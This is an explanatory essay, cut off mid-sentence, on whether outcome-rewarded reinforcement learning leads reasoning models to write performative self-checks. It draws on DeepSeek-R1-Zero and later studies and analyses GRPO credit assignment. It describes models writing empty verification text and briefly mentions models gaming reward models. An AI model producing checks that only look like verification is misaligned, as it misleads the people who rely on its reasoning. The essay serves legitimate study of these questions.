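# Whether outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning produces performative self-verification in reasoning models

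## Outcome rewards and the checking text that appears under them

Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. Much of that working reads as checking, as when the text breaks off with "wait", announces a verification, or goes through a finished solution again. Developers train many of these models with outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, sometimes with a small term for format. This signal does not score the checking itself. Training may still have reinforced the checking because it catches errors. Alternatively, the checking may merely accompany rewarded answers without reducing the reward, in which case the self-verification is performative.

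*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of such text in a response to a school exercise. The exercise is to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, which locate a point by its distance from the origin and an angle. The response starts to calculate the angle from 3/0, then breaks off with "Wait, division by zero? That's undefined." It then places the point on the positive vertical axis and correctly gives a distance of 3 and an angle of π/2. It continues with "Wait a minute, let me visualize this to ensure I'm correct" and, a little later, "just to make sure, let me think about another approach". The final answer is still (3, π/2).

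All of these passages are checking text, meaning reasoning that reads as verifying, doubting or redoing earlier work, whether or not it has any effect. The remark about division by zero identifies a real obstacle, and the approach changes after it. The remarks after the correct answer do not change that answer, and their wording does not show whether the checking would have revealed a mistake.

### How the training works

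A training step begins with a question whose answer the developers already know. The model generates several rollouts, which are complete responses containing both reasoning and an answer. Because each rollout is sampled randomly, they may differ in the mistakes they make and in how much checking text they contain, if any. A program then scores only the final answer, typically giving a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, it runs the submitted code against test cases.

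Researchers call outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, when a program can check whether the answer is right. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the later training stages of open language models. The usual practice at the time was to score responses with a separate network called a reward model. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that outputs only right or wrong.

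A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy question nearly every rollout earns it, while on a hard one a single success is informative. Training algorithms therefore turn the reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes as its baseline the average score of the rollouts on the same question. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

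$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

or in words, the rollout's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with five responses to one mathematics problem, three right and two wrong. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct response has an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. Had only one rollout in sixteen been right, the formula would give that one +3.9 and each of the others −0.26. When all the rollouts succeed, or all fail, none of them differs from the mean and the correctness reward gives the model nothing to learn from that question.

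The last step changes the model's parameters. A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Its logarithm is therefore a sum with one term per token. If one leaves out the parts of GRPO that keep each update small, the parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t})$$

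where $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, after the question $q$ and all the tokens before it. (A common form of GRPO also divides the inner sum by the rollout's length.) A single number, $A_i$, multiplies every term in the inner sum. A positive advantage makes each token of the rollout more likely in its place, and a negative one makes each less likely. *DeepSeekMath* contrasts this with process supervision, which scores the separate steps of the reasoning. The single value per rollout has remained the normal arrangement: *SAEPO* (2026), which proposes token-by-token advantages as a replacement, describes it as typical of outcome-supervised training.

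Checking text gets the same advantage as everything else in the rollout. Suppose one rollout in the group of five above solves the problem in ten lines, verifies the answer for another twenty, and ends with the same correct answer. Every token in those twenty lines has an advantage of +0.82, the same as the tokens in the step that solved the problem. If another rollout carefully checks its work and finds a real error, but then makes a new one in the last line, every token in the check has an advantage of −1.22.

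Within one rollout, credit can go to entirely the wrong text, but much of this error averages out over many rollouts. Given the same preceding work, text that doesn't affect correctness is as likely to appear before a wrong answer as before a right one, so its positive and negative updates tend to cancel. Text that makes a correct answer more likely gets a net positive update. The formula does not determine how completely the errors average out in a real training run, where samples are limited and all tokens share parameters, so this has to be measured.

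### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's model DeepSeek-R1-Zero made checking text famous. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described the model in January 2025, and a revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September. The team started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which means it had been pretrained on text but had not yet had any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The team applied GRPO to it directly, skipping the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked examples, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

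The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between designated tags. Once every rollout on a question follows the format, the format term is the same for all of them and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean, so only correctness distinguishes the rollouts. The prompt asked for a reasoning process followed by an answer, and the team deliberately left out any instruction to reflect. The team also avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had observed that, in large-scale training, a model can find ways to raise its score from a reward model without doing the task better.

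Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition exam that researchers use as a benchmark, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January report and to 77.9% in the *Nature* version. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

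To track the checking text, the team asked three experts for words that signal reflection and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". According to the expanded text of *DeepSeek-R1*, the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold from the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

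These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Responses that grow from hundreds of tokens to thousands will contain more of almost any common word, and "but" and "however" are ordinary words in any explanation. Some of the spike in "wait" may also come from a higher limit on response length, which was introduced at around the same time. Guo and colleagues describe the growth in thinking time as "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", but they also report that they doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and that length and accuracy both jumped as a result.

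The best-known evidence is a single passage that the January report presents as an "aha moment". An intermediate version of the model is working on a problem about the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares the equation twice and reaches a fourth-degree polynomial in x. It then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It proposes to re-evaluate the work step by step, writes down the original equation, and squares both sides. The printed excerpt breaks off soon after, with the second pass following the same route as the first. The passage is a clear example of checking text, but it is weak evidence that checking repairs mistakes, because the excerpt contains neither a mistake nor a changed answer. In the *Nature* version, "aha moment" refers more broadly to a sudden increase in the use of "wait" during training, with the same passage as the example.

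The DeepSeek team's claims also shifted a little. In January the team wrote that reflection and the exploration of alternative approaches "arise spontaneously" from the model's interaction with the training environment and significantly enhance its reasoning. Guo and colleagues kept the main point, writing that "we do not explicitly teach the model how to reason", and still credited the reflective strategies with substantially better performance. In their more guarded conclusion, they wrote that self-verification and reflection "seemed to emerge organically".

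Other publications repeated the stronger form of the claim. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* relayed DeepSeek's account that the model learnt to verify its workings by being rewarded for correct answers. More than a year later, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still described self-verification and error correction as developing "spontaneously" under a binary reward for correctness.

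The DeepSeek figures show that checking text, response length and accuracy rose together over one training run. Checking could have caused the rise in accuracy, or it could equally have been a by-product of whatever did. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a link at the level of individual responses by running DeepSeek-R1-Zero on MATH questions in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They found reflection more often than in the base model, but responses containing it were not necessarily more accurate. That result is also a correlation, and harder questions may well prompt more checking, which would hide a benefit.

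### Three claims about checking

People who doubt the DeepSeek account often suspect that the checking is for show. This suspicion combines the claims that checks rarely change an answer, that they don't respond to errors, and that outcome reward is the cause. But checks that rarely change an answer may still respond to errors, and if they don't, outcome reward may not be the reason.

The frequency claim, that checking text rarely changes the answer, is the easiest to test because it only requires reading rollouts and noting the answers in them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* for eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find each place a candidate answer appears in a rollout, then compared each candidate with the next. A check is confirmatory if the candidate stays the same, whether right or wrong, and corrective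 if a right candidate replaces a wrong one. Over 90% of the checks were confirmatory.

The sensitivity claim is that the checking could not have changed the answer because it does not respond to errors. Strictly, a check is performative if the model would have written the same checking text and given the same answer even if the work had contained an error. Because this definition depends on what would have happened in a different case, counting observed outcomes cannot by itself show that a check is performative.

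The 90% figure alone does not show whether the checks respond to errors. Many of the confirmatory checks that Kang and colleagues counted follow a correct answer, which even a perfect checker would leave unchanged. Similarly, a smoke alarm that stays silent through a year without a fire may be working or may have a dead battery. Wrong answers that survive a check are more informative, but the check may still respond to errors and have been too weak to catch that one. The direct test is to take the same piece of work with and without a mistake and compare the checking that follows.

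Such a test also has to specify the kind of mistake, because a check can be sensitive to some errors and not others. The expanded text of *DeepSeek-R1* includes, among its data samples, a solution to a problem that comes down to finding the whole number n for which √(n⁴ + 289) is also whole. After the solution reaches that expression, there is a remark that it seems too simple, followed by a list presented as a check of the steps. The list begins with "I set up the Lagrangian correctly", which refers to the optimisation method used, and ends with "Yeah, that seems to check out". This part asserts that the set-up is right without redoing it. Later, the solution arrives at n = 12 and substitutes it back into the expression, where 20,736 + 289 = 21,025, whose square root is 145. Most wrong values of n would not give a whole number if the calculation were actually carried out, so this check could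 reveal a mistake in solving for n. It would not reveal a mistake in deriving the expression, because it takes the expression as given. Even for n, the wording does not prove that the check is sensitive. An experimenter would have to insert a wrong value and see whether the written arithmetic came out differently.

The definition of "performative" does not require an audience or a motive, although in everyday use the word suggests someone acting for an audience. A model can produce a performative check without any wish to mislead, simply because "let me verify" is a likely continuation after a finished solution. A check can also be performative when the answer is right, in which case it misleads only a reader who takes it as extra evidence.

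Evidence that a model's checks are insensitive does not show that outcome reward produced them, since the model might have written such checks before any reward was applied. Liu and colleagues found "Aha", "wait" and talk of verifying the problem in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained. A large difference between a model before and after further training is not always due to reward either. Zhu and colleagues found reflection in about 0.6% of a small pretrained model's responses, compared with almost 100% for its fine-tuned counterpart. But DeepSeek made that counterpart by distillation, training a small model to imitate text from DeepSeek-R1, and did not apply outcome reward to the small model.

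The count of "wait" rose during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outcome-reward training, which is evidence of how much checking text such training produces, but not of whether the checks work. A base model that had learned checking phrases from web pages might write mostly empty checks, and outcome-reward training could then multiply them or replace them with working ones. The count would rise either way. To tell which happened, researchers would need to plant the same errors in one model's work before and after training, and compare the result with a run that used a different reward.

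## The view that outcome reward teaches models to imitate checking

On the most sceptical view, outcome reward teaches a model to imitate checking without teaching it to check. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Suppose a model solves an equation correctly in two rollouts and writes "let me verify" in both. In one, it substitutes the solution back into the equation and works out each side. In the other, it does no arithmetic and just writes that both sides agree. Both final answers are correct, so the update reinforces the empty sentence as strongly as the real substitution.

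GRPO assigns a single advantage to each response, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) list as a formal property in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) base a broader criticism on this property in *RL in Name Only?*. Reinforcement learning normally has to work out which of many actions earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. They argue that GRPO skips this problem by spreading the final reward evenly over all the tokens. Under some simplifying assumptions, they show that GRPO reduces to a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which a program sorts the model's own responses into right and wrong and the model learns to reproduce the right ones and avoid the wrong ones. On school arithmetic problems and a number puzzle, this simpler procedure performed about as well as GRPO. If they are right, GRPO training is close to literal imitation of the model's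 own successful responses.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, apply the point to error correction. No part of the reward signal is specific to the moment when a model finds and fixes an error. They conclude that outcome reward amplifies a habit the model already had and does not teach it to recover from a particular mistake.

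### "Superficial self-reflection"

Empty checking is usually called "superficial self-reflection", a term from the February 2025 blog post *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. In it, Liu, Chen and colleagues sorted a base model's reflections into four patterns and called only two of them superficial. In those two, the model either introduced an error into a correct answer or repeated itself without producing a valid one. In the other two, it confirmed a correct answer or corrected a wrong one.

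This distinction differs from the one between performative and real checks. A check can be performative without being superficial in their sense, as when a model confirms a correct answer by reflex. If a model actually redoes a calculation but makes a mistake, the check is superficial even though it isn't performative.

Liu and colleagues also coined the phrase for models that had received no reinforcement learning. They counted reflection keywords in the output of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model, and found most of them in responses with wrong answers. They wrote that the overall reinforcement learning process turns superficial reflection into effective reflection, because doing so raises the expected reward. Their work therefore does not support the claim that outcome reward causes superficial reflection, though sceptics who make that claim often use the phrase.

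*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, applies the term to outcome-trained models. It argues that a model may learn to produce correct answers under outcome reward without learning to assess its own work, and that such a model struggles to find flaws in its reasoning.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an "effective reflection ratio", the share of all reflection keywords that occur in responses with a correct answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the ratio was 0.26 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which the paper presents as a sign of serious ineffective reflection. The ratio can't support that conclusion, because it counts ten empty checks after a correct answer as ten effective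 reflections, and a sound check as ineffective if the final answer is still wrong. The model got 55.6% of its answers right, so the ratio would have been about 0.56 if right and wrong responses had contained equal numbers of reflection keywords. The lower figure means that wrong responses contained more of them, which one would also expect of a model that checks more when its work is going badly.

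### Checking that 222 is a multiple of 30

*Trust, But Verify* includes an example of a weak check by a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with outcome reward alone. The problem asks for the least positive multiple of 30 that can be written with only the digits 0 and 2. The model proposes 222 on the grounds that it is divisible by 2 and by 3. It then writes "Let's verify" and repeats both tests, showing that 222 is even and that its digits add up to 6, which is divisible by 3. From this it wrongly concludes that 222 is "indeed a multiple of 30".

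A number divisible by 2 and 3 is a multiple of 6. A multiple of 30 must also be divisible by 5, and an even number divisible by 5 ends in 0. The correct answer is 2220.

The check repeats the mistake in the solution, because both assume that only the factors 2 and 3 matter. It could still catch an error in applying the rules for those two factors, but not the omission of a third rule. If the candidate had been 200, for example, the digit sum would have been 2 and the test for 3 would have failed, provided the model actually calculated the sum.

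This rollout did not earn a reward. In that study, a correct answer in the required format scored 1 and a wrong one scored −0.5, so training would have discouraged this text relative to a correct rollout. The sceptics' concern would apply if the model had reached 2220 and then tested only for 2 and 3, because its check would have been just as incomplete but its reward would have been 1. A second model in the study, which was also rewarded for verifying solutions, did reach 2220 and tested it for divisibility by 10 and by 3. Outcome reward would give this rollout and the hypothetical one the same score, even though only this one contains a complete check.

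### Why accompanying a reward is not enough

Equal credit for real and empty checks does not alone explain why a model would write more empty ones. Training reinforces the empty checks in correct rollouts, but updates to text that doesn't affect correctness tend to cancel over many rollouts. A standard result about policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, makes this precise.

Let $h$ be the question and all the text so far, and let $a$ be one of the continuations the model might write next. The model gives $a$ the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the average reward of rollouts that continue with $a$. The expected update from the choice made at this point is

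$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\, Q(h,a) \;=\; \sum_a Q(h,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Now suppose that the choice makes no difference to the reward, so that $Q(h,a)$ has the same value $Q(h)$ for every continuation. It can then move outside the sum:

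$$Q(h) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid h) \;=\; Q(h)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) \;=\; Q(h)\, \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

The probabilities of a model's possible actions add up to 1 whatever its parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. OpenAI's teaching chapter *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization* calls this the Expected Grad-Log-Prob lemma and uses it to show that rewards received before an action contribute nothing, on average, to the update for that action. The same is true of later rewards that the action cannot affect.

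Suppose the model has just finished a correct solution. It stops there with probability 0.7 and adds an empty check with probability 0.3, and the advantage is +0.82 either way. When it writes the check, the update raises the check's logit, the score from which the model computes the check's probability, by an amount proportional to 0.82 × 0.7, or 0.574. When it stops, the update reinforces stopping, which lowers the check's logit by an amount proportional to 0.82 × 0.3, or 0.246. The average change is 0.3 × 0.574 − 0.7 × 0.246, which is zero, so correct rollouts without the check cancel the effect of correct rollouts with it.

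Describing GRPO as filtered imitation leads to the same conclusion. If 30% of rollouts add an empty check at a certain point, then about 30% of the correct rollouts that pass through that point will contain one. A model that imitates those rollouts will keep adding the check about 30% of the time.

Checking can correlate with reward even when the reward does not, on average, reinforce it. Suppose a model checks its work only after tidy solutions, which are right 90% of the time, and never after messy ones, which are right 40% of the time. Most checks will then accompany correct answers. But a tidy solution is right 90% of the time with or without the check, so the expected push towards checking is zero. The fact that the reward ignores the quality of the check is therefore not enough on its own to support the sceptical view.

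### What could make empty checks multiply

Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear why reflective behaviour emerges under this kind of training. The lemma narrows the possible explanations to those in which one of its conditions fails.

The most promising explanation is that a model uses the same parameters for every question, whereas the calculation above treats each piece of preceding text separately. On hard problems, where first attempts often fail, a check can correct the answer, so training tends to make "let me verify" more likely. On easy problems, checks change nothing and the expected effect of training on the phrase is zero. But an update that makes the phrase more likely after a hard problem will probably also make it more likely after an easy one, where training does nothing to reverse the increase. The phrase may also spread more readily than the work that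 should follow it, because the right calculation is different for each problem while the phrase stays the same.

Liu and colleagues reported a result that fits this explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter base model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1 and a correct one earned 1. For the first 88 steps the model mostly learned to finish within the length limit and format its answer, and responses got shorter. Then it began to make more attempts per response, and more of its answers were correct. "As a side effect", they wrote, it also produced more superficial self-reflections. Shared parameters may have caused this side effect, but that is a conjecture, which someone could test by varying the mix of hard and easy problems in training. Sceptics who accept the explanation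 would also have to accept that checking is useful in some cases, and that empty checks are a by-product of real ones.

Chance could also play a part. The lemma is about averages, but a training run uses a limited number of samples, and the OpenAI chapter notes that terms with zero mean still add noise. A phrase that makes no difference to the reward can become more common because it appeared by chance in a few more successful rollouts than expected. Chen and colleagues studied an extreme case in which a coin toss decides every reward. The average advantage is then exactly zero, yet they prove that the expected diversity of the model's output still changes, by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. So a model can drift under rewards that carry no information. But this drift does not systematically favour checking over stopping, so it could explain a rise in one run but would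 produce a fall in another. It is therefore a poor explanation for a rise that many teams observe.

There is better evidence that meaningless rewards can strengthen a habit the model already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, GRPO with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Before this training, 65% of the model's responses included code that it wrote as part of its reasoning but could not run. That share rose to over 90% under rewards unrelated to correctness.

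The cause is in dispute. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the growth to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. This limit leaves more room for tokens that are already likely. But in Chen and colleagues' runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they switched it off. They argue instead that random rewards do less damage to models that are mostly right already. Whatever the cause, the code result shows that a habit can grow without being selected for correctness. But writing code is different from checking, so extending the result to checking text is conjecture.

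A simpler proposal is that the model already had the habit of checking before training and nothing penalised it. This explains why checking persists, but not why it becomes more frequent. Training can also penalise checking, because checks use tokens and a rollout that reaches the length limit before giving an answer gets no reward. The effect is visible in the early steps of the Countdown run, when training suppressed long wrong responses and average length fell sharply.

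The lemma also leaves room for a mechanism that favours empty checks directly. If each continuation has its own logit, the expected push on the logit of $a$ is

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,\bigl[\,Q(h,a) - \bar{Q}(h)\,\bigr]$$

where $\bar{Q}(h)$ is the average reward over all the continuations the model might write. An empty check gets a positive push whenever some alternative is worse, and a real check by an unreliable model can be worse. Suppose the first answer is right 95% of the time, and a real check repairs 30% of wrong answers but spoils 2% of right ones. It gains 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, and loses 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9 points. Training would then move probability away from the real check and towards both stopping and the empty check. If the first answer were right only half the time, the same check would gain 15 points and lose 1, and training would favour it.

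Models trained only on outcome reward sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one while checking it. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with a variant of GRPO and described a "prevalent" pattern it called the "Oops Moment". In one rollout, the model reached the correct answer, 3507, then wrote "Wait, let me double check", introduced conditions not in the problem, and finished with 15. It is unknown whether this happens often enough to make training favour empty checks.

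Finally, the loss can be biased. The lemma assumes that a rollout's weight does not depend on the continuation, but a common form of GRPO divides by the rollout's length, and Liu and colleagues pointed out that this favours long wrong responses. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth in response length to the even spread of credit combined with this scaling by length. The even spread would not be enough on its own.

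### What the view predicts

If the sceptics are right, a model's checks should tend to miss planted errors. If the empty checks are a habit carried over from hard problems, they should miss the most errors on easy problems, where the model rarely needed to check during training. If they also miss errors on hard problems, imitation would be the better explanation.

The view also implies that, as training proceeds, models should write more checking text without getting better at detecting errors. Some figures in *Trust, But Verify* are relevant to the claim about error detection. Liu, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes with outcome reward alone, and compared how well the models scored their own solutions before and after training. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

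| Model size | Problems solved, base | Problems solved, trained | Own solutions scored correctly, base | Own solutions scored correctly, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.1% | 24.0% | 20.2% | 26.8% |
| 3 billion | 14.1% | 32.5% | 25.3% | 35.8% |
| 7 billion | 17.5% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 46.6% |

The largest model more than doubled the share of problems it solved but got slightly worse at judging its solutions. The two smaller models improved at both. A model that approved every solution it wrote would be right exactly as often as its solutions were, and the trained models did only 3 to 5 percentage points better than that. The smaller models may therefore have become better judges mainly because they had more correct solutions to approve, so their improvement is not clear evidence against the prediction.

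The match in averages does not prove that the models approved nearly everything, since a mixture of wrong approvals and wrong rejections could give the same averages. The scores also came from a separate prompt that asked for a verdict on a finished solution. A model could do badly at that unfamiliar task and still catch errors when it checks its own work while solving a problem.

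## The view that outcome reward favours checks that catch errors

The opposing view holds that outcome reward selects for good checking, because a check that turns a wrong answer into a right one raises the rollout's reward from 0 to 1. Yin and colleagues are right that no part of the reward is specific to the moment of repair. But over many rollouts, continuations that repair wrong answers earn more on average than continuations that stop, and training raises the probability of whatever earns more than average. If this view is correct, it explains the emergence of reflection that the DeepSeek team reported.

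### The net gain from a check

How strongly training favours a check depends on three quantities. Let $p$ be first-answer accuracy, the share of rollouts whose first candidate answer is correct. Let $d$ be the chance that a check repairs a wrong answer, and $f$ the chance that it spoils a right one. A model that stops at its first answer has an average reward of $p$. If it checks, it keeps $p(1-f)$ of its right answers and gains $(1-p)d$ from repairs, so the net gain is

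$$p(1-f) + (1-p)d - p \;=\; (1-p)d - pf$$

Suppose a check corrects a fraction $d$ = 12% of wrong answers and spoils a fraction $f$ = 1% of right ones. If the first answer is right with probability $p$ = 75%, the check gains 0.25 × 0.12, or 3 percentage points, and loses 0.75 × 0.01, or 0.75 points, for a net gain of 2.25 points. If $p$ is 95%, the same check gains 0.6 points and loses 0.95, for a net loss of 0.35 points. The net gain is zero when $p = d/(d+f)$, which is about 92% here. Right answers that are lost because the check uses up the length limit before the model outputs them also count towards $f$.

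An empty check has $d = f = 0$, so its net gain is zero on every question, and training neither rewards nor punishes it relative to stopping. This changes when the model might also write a real check. The table shows the expected push on each continuation's logit, in thousandths, for a model that has just given its first answer. The real check has the values of $d$ and $f$ used above.

| Continuation | Probability | Push when p = 0.75 | Push when p = 0.95 |
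|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.5 | −2.25 | +0.35 |
| Empty check | 0.3 | −1.35 | +0.21 |
| Real check | 0.2 | +3.60 | −0.56 |

On the harder questions, outcome reward makes the model more likely to do the real check and less likely to stop or do the empty check. On the easier questions the effect reverses, but it is only about a sixth as large.

These pushes are small compared with the noise in a few rollouts. At 75% accuracy, a gain of 2.25 percentage points equals one standard error only with about 740 rollouts that include a check and 740 that don't. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on more than 5 million rollouts, so even a weak preference could accumulate.

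Selection also weakens on the hardest questions, where many groups of rollouts contain no success. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) points out that such groups have no contrast in reward. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain no success. The pressure towards good checking should therefore be strongest on questions that are hard for the model but that it sometimes gets right.

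### Rejecting an answer and trying again

The formula treats $d$ and $f$ as fixed, but they depend on how a check works. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, separate producing an answer from deciding whether to keep it. Suppose a model rejects wrong answers with probability $w$ and right ones with probability $r$, and that a new attempt is right with the same probability $p$ as the first. One round of checking then has $d = wp$ and $f = r(1-p)$, and the net gain becomes

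$$p(1-p)(w - r)$$

This kind of checking helps whenever the model rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar condition for step-by-step checking. On easy questions the gain shrinks towards zero but does not turn negative, because a needless second attempt usually reaches the right answer again. The gain turns negative only if checking does more damage than a fresh attempt would, for example when the model adds conditions that are not in the problem.

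Zhao and colleagues allow repeated retries, which gives an overall accuracy of

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1 - [\,pr + (1-p)w\,]}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $w = 0.5$ and $r = 0$, accuracy rises from 20% to 33%.

They tested this account on multiplication with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one version with reinforcement learning and another to imitate worked solutions that included reflection. Both versions were trained on problems with four-digit and five-digit factors, then tested on multiplying a three-digit number by a number with three to nine digits. The two were about equally accurate up to 3 × 5 digits. At 3 × 6 digits the reinforcement-learning version scored 90% and the imitation version 49%, and at 3 × 9 digits the scores were 34% and 0%.

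Both versions nearly always kept right answers. But on the longer problems, the reinforcement-learning version still rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers, while the imitation version's rejection rate fell towards zero. This is good evidence that the reinforcement-learning version's checking responded to errors, at least on this task. It is weaker evidence about what outcome reward adds, because the comparison is with imitation and does not show how often the original model rejected its wrong answers.

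Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the same advantage weighting both the tokens of an attempt and the decision to keep or reject it. Sceptics cite this equal weighting as a reason to expect empty checks, but it does not show which side is right.

### Which models improve under reinforcement learning

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied why the same training helps some models much more than others. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the Countdown number puzzle. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus of 0.1 for correct format. They used PPO, a relative of GRPO that estimates its baseline with a second network. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

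The team used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' reasoning:

- verification, or checking a result against what the problem requires
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that has failed
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before training, Qwen showed more of all four behaviours than Llama. Around step 30, Qwen's accuracy and response length rose sharply, and it verified and backtracked more often. Llama did little of either throughout training.

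Because Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, the team also changed Llama's starting behaviour directly. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used specified behaviours, a step they call priming, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Llama improved substantially after priming with examples that contained backtracking, and matched or exceeded Qwen. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real examples, left it at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not produce the improvement.

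In another version, every priming example showed the right behaviours but ended in a wrong solution. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as it had with correct examples. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the presence of the behaviours matters more than the correctness of the solutions. On the selection view, priming taught Llama to check and backtrack, and outcome reward then favoured the checks and backtracking that led to right answers.

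The result does not show that outcome reward turned empty checks into real ones, because a failed Countdown solution can still contain good checks. For example, it might correctly rule out a combination that gives 22 when the target is different, but never reach the right combination. The checks Llama learned from the wrong solutions may therefore have already worked.

How the behaviours changed during training is better evidence of selection. After priming with all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. But each of the latter two persisted when the examples paired it with backtracking alone. This makes sense if training favours a behaviour relative to the available alternatives, but it also means the results do not give a fixed ranking of useful behaviours.

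Qwen's reasoning also changed late in training. At first it commented explicitly on failed attempts, noting for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it dropped these comments but kept trying one combination after another until it reached the target. This is difficult to explain if outcome reward mainly reinforces the appearance of checking, but makes sense if it favours the search, with or without commentary.

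Countdown is an especially favourable case for this view. Simple arithmetic shows whether a candidate reaches the target, so a check can catch nearly every wrong answer with little risk of rejecting a right one. Many mathematics problems lack such a test. The priming experiment also cannot isolate the effect of verification, because all five sets of behavioural examples included backtracking. For the backtracking-only set, Claude was told not to verify its answers.

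Gandhi and colleagues also further pretrained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, selected and rewritten to include the four behaviours. After reinforcement learning, this model performed about as well as Qwen, while one trained on similar text with few of the behaviours improved little. What reinforcement learning selects thus seems to depend heavily on what the model already does, since it can only amplify behaviour that appears in some successful rollouts.

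### Whether right answers select for right reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make a more general argument that covers all of a model's reasoning. They call reasoning correct if it is both logically accurate and complete. Let $c$ be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and $\beta$ the chance of a right answer after incorrect reasoning. The average reward is $\mu = c\alpha + (1-c)\beta$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantages in a large group are

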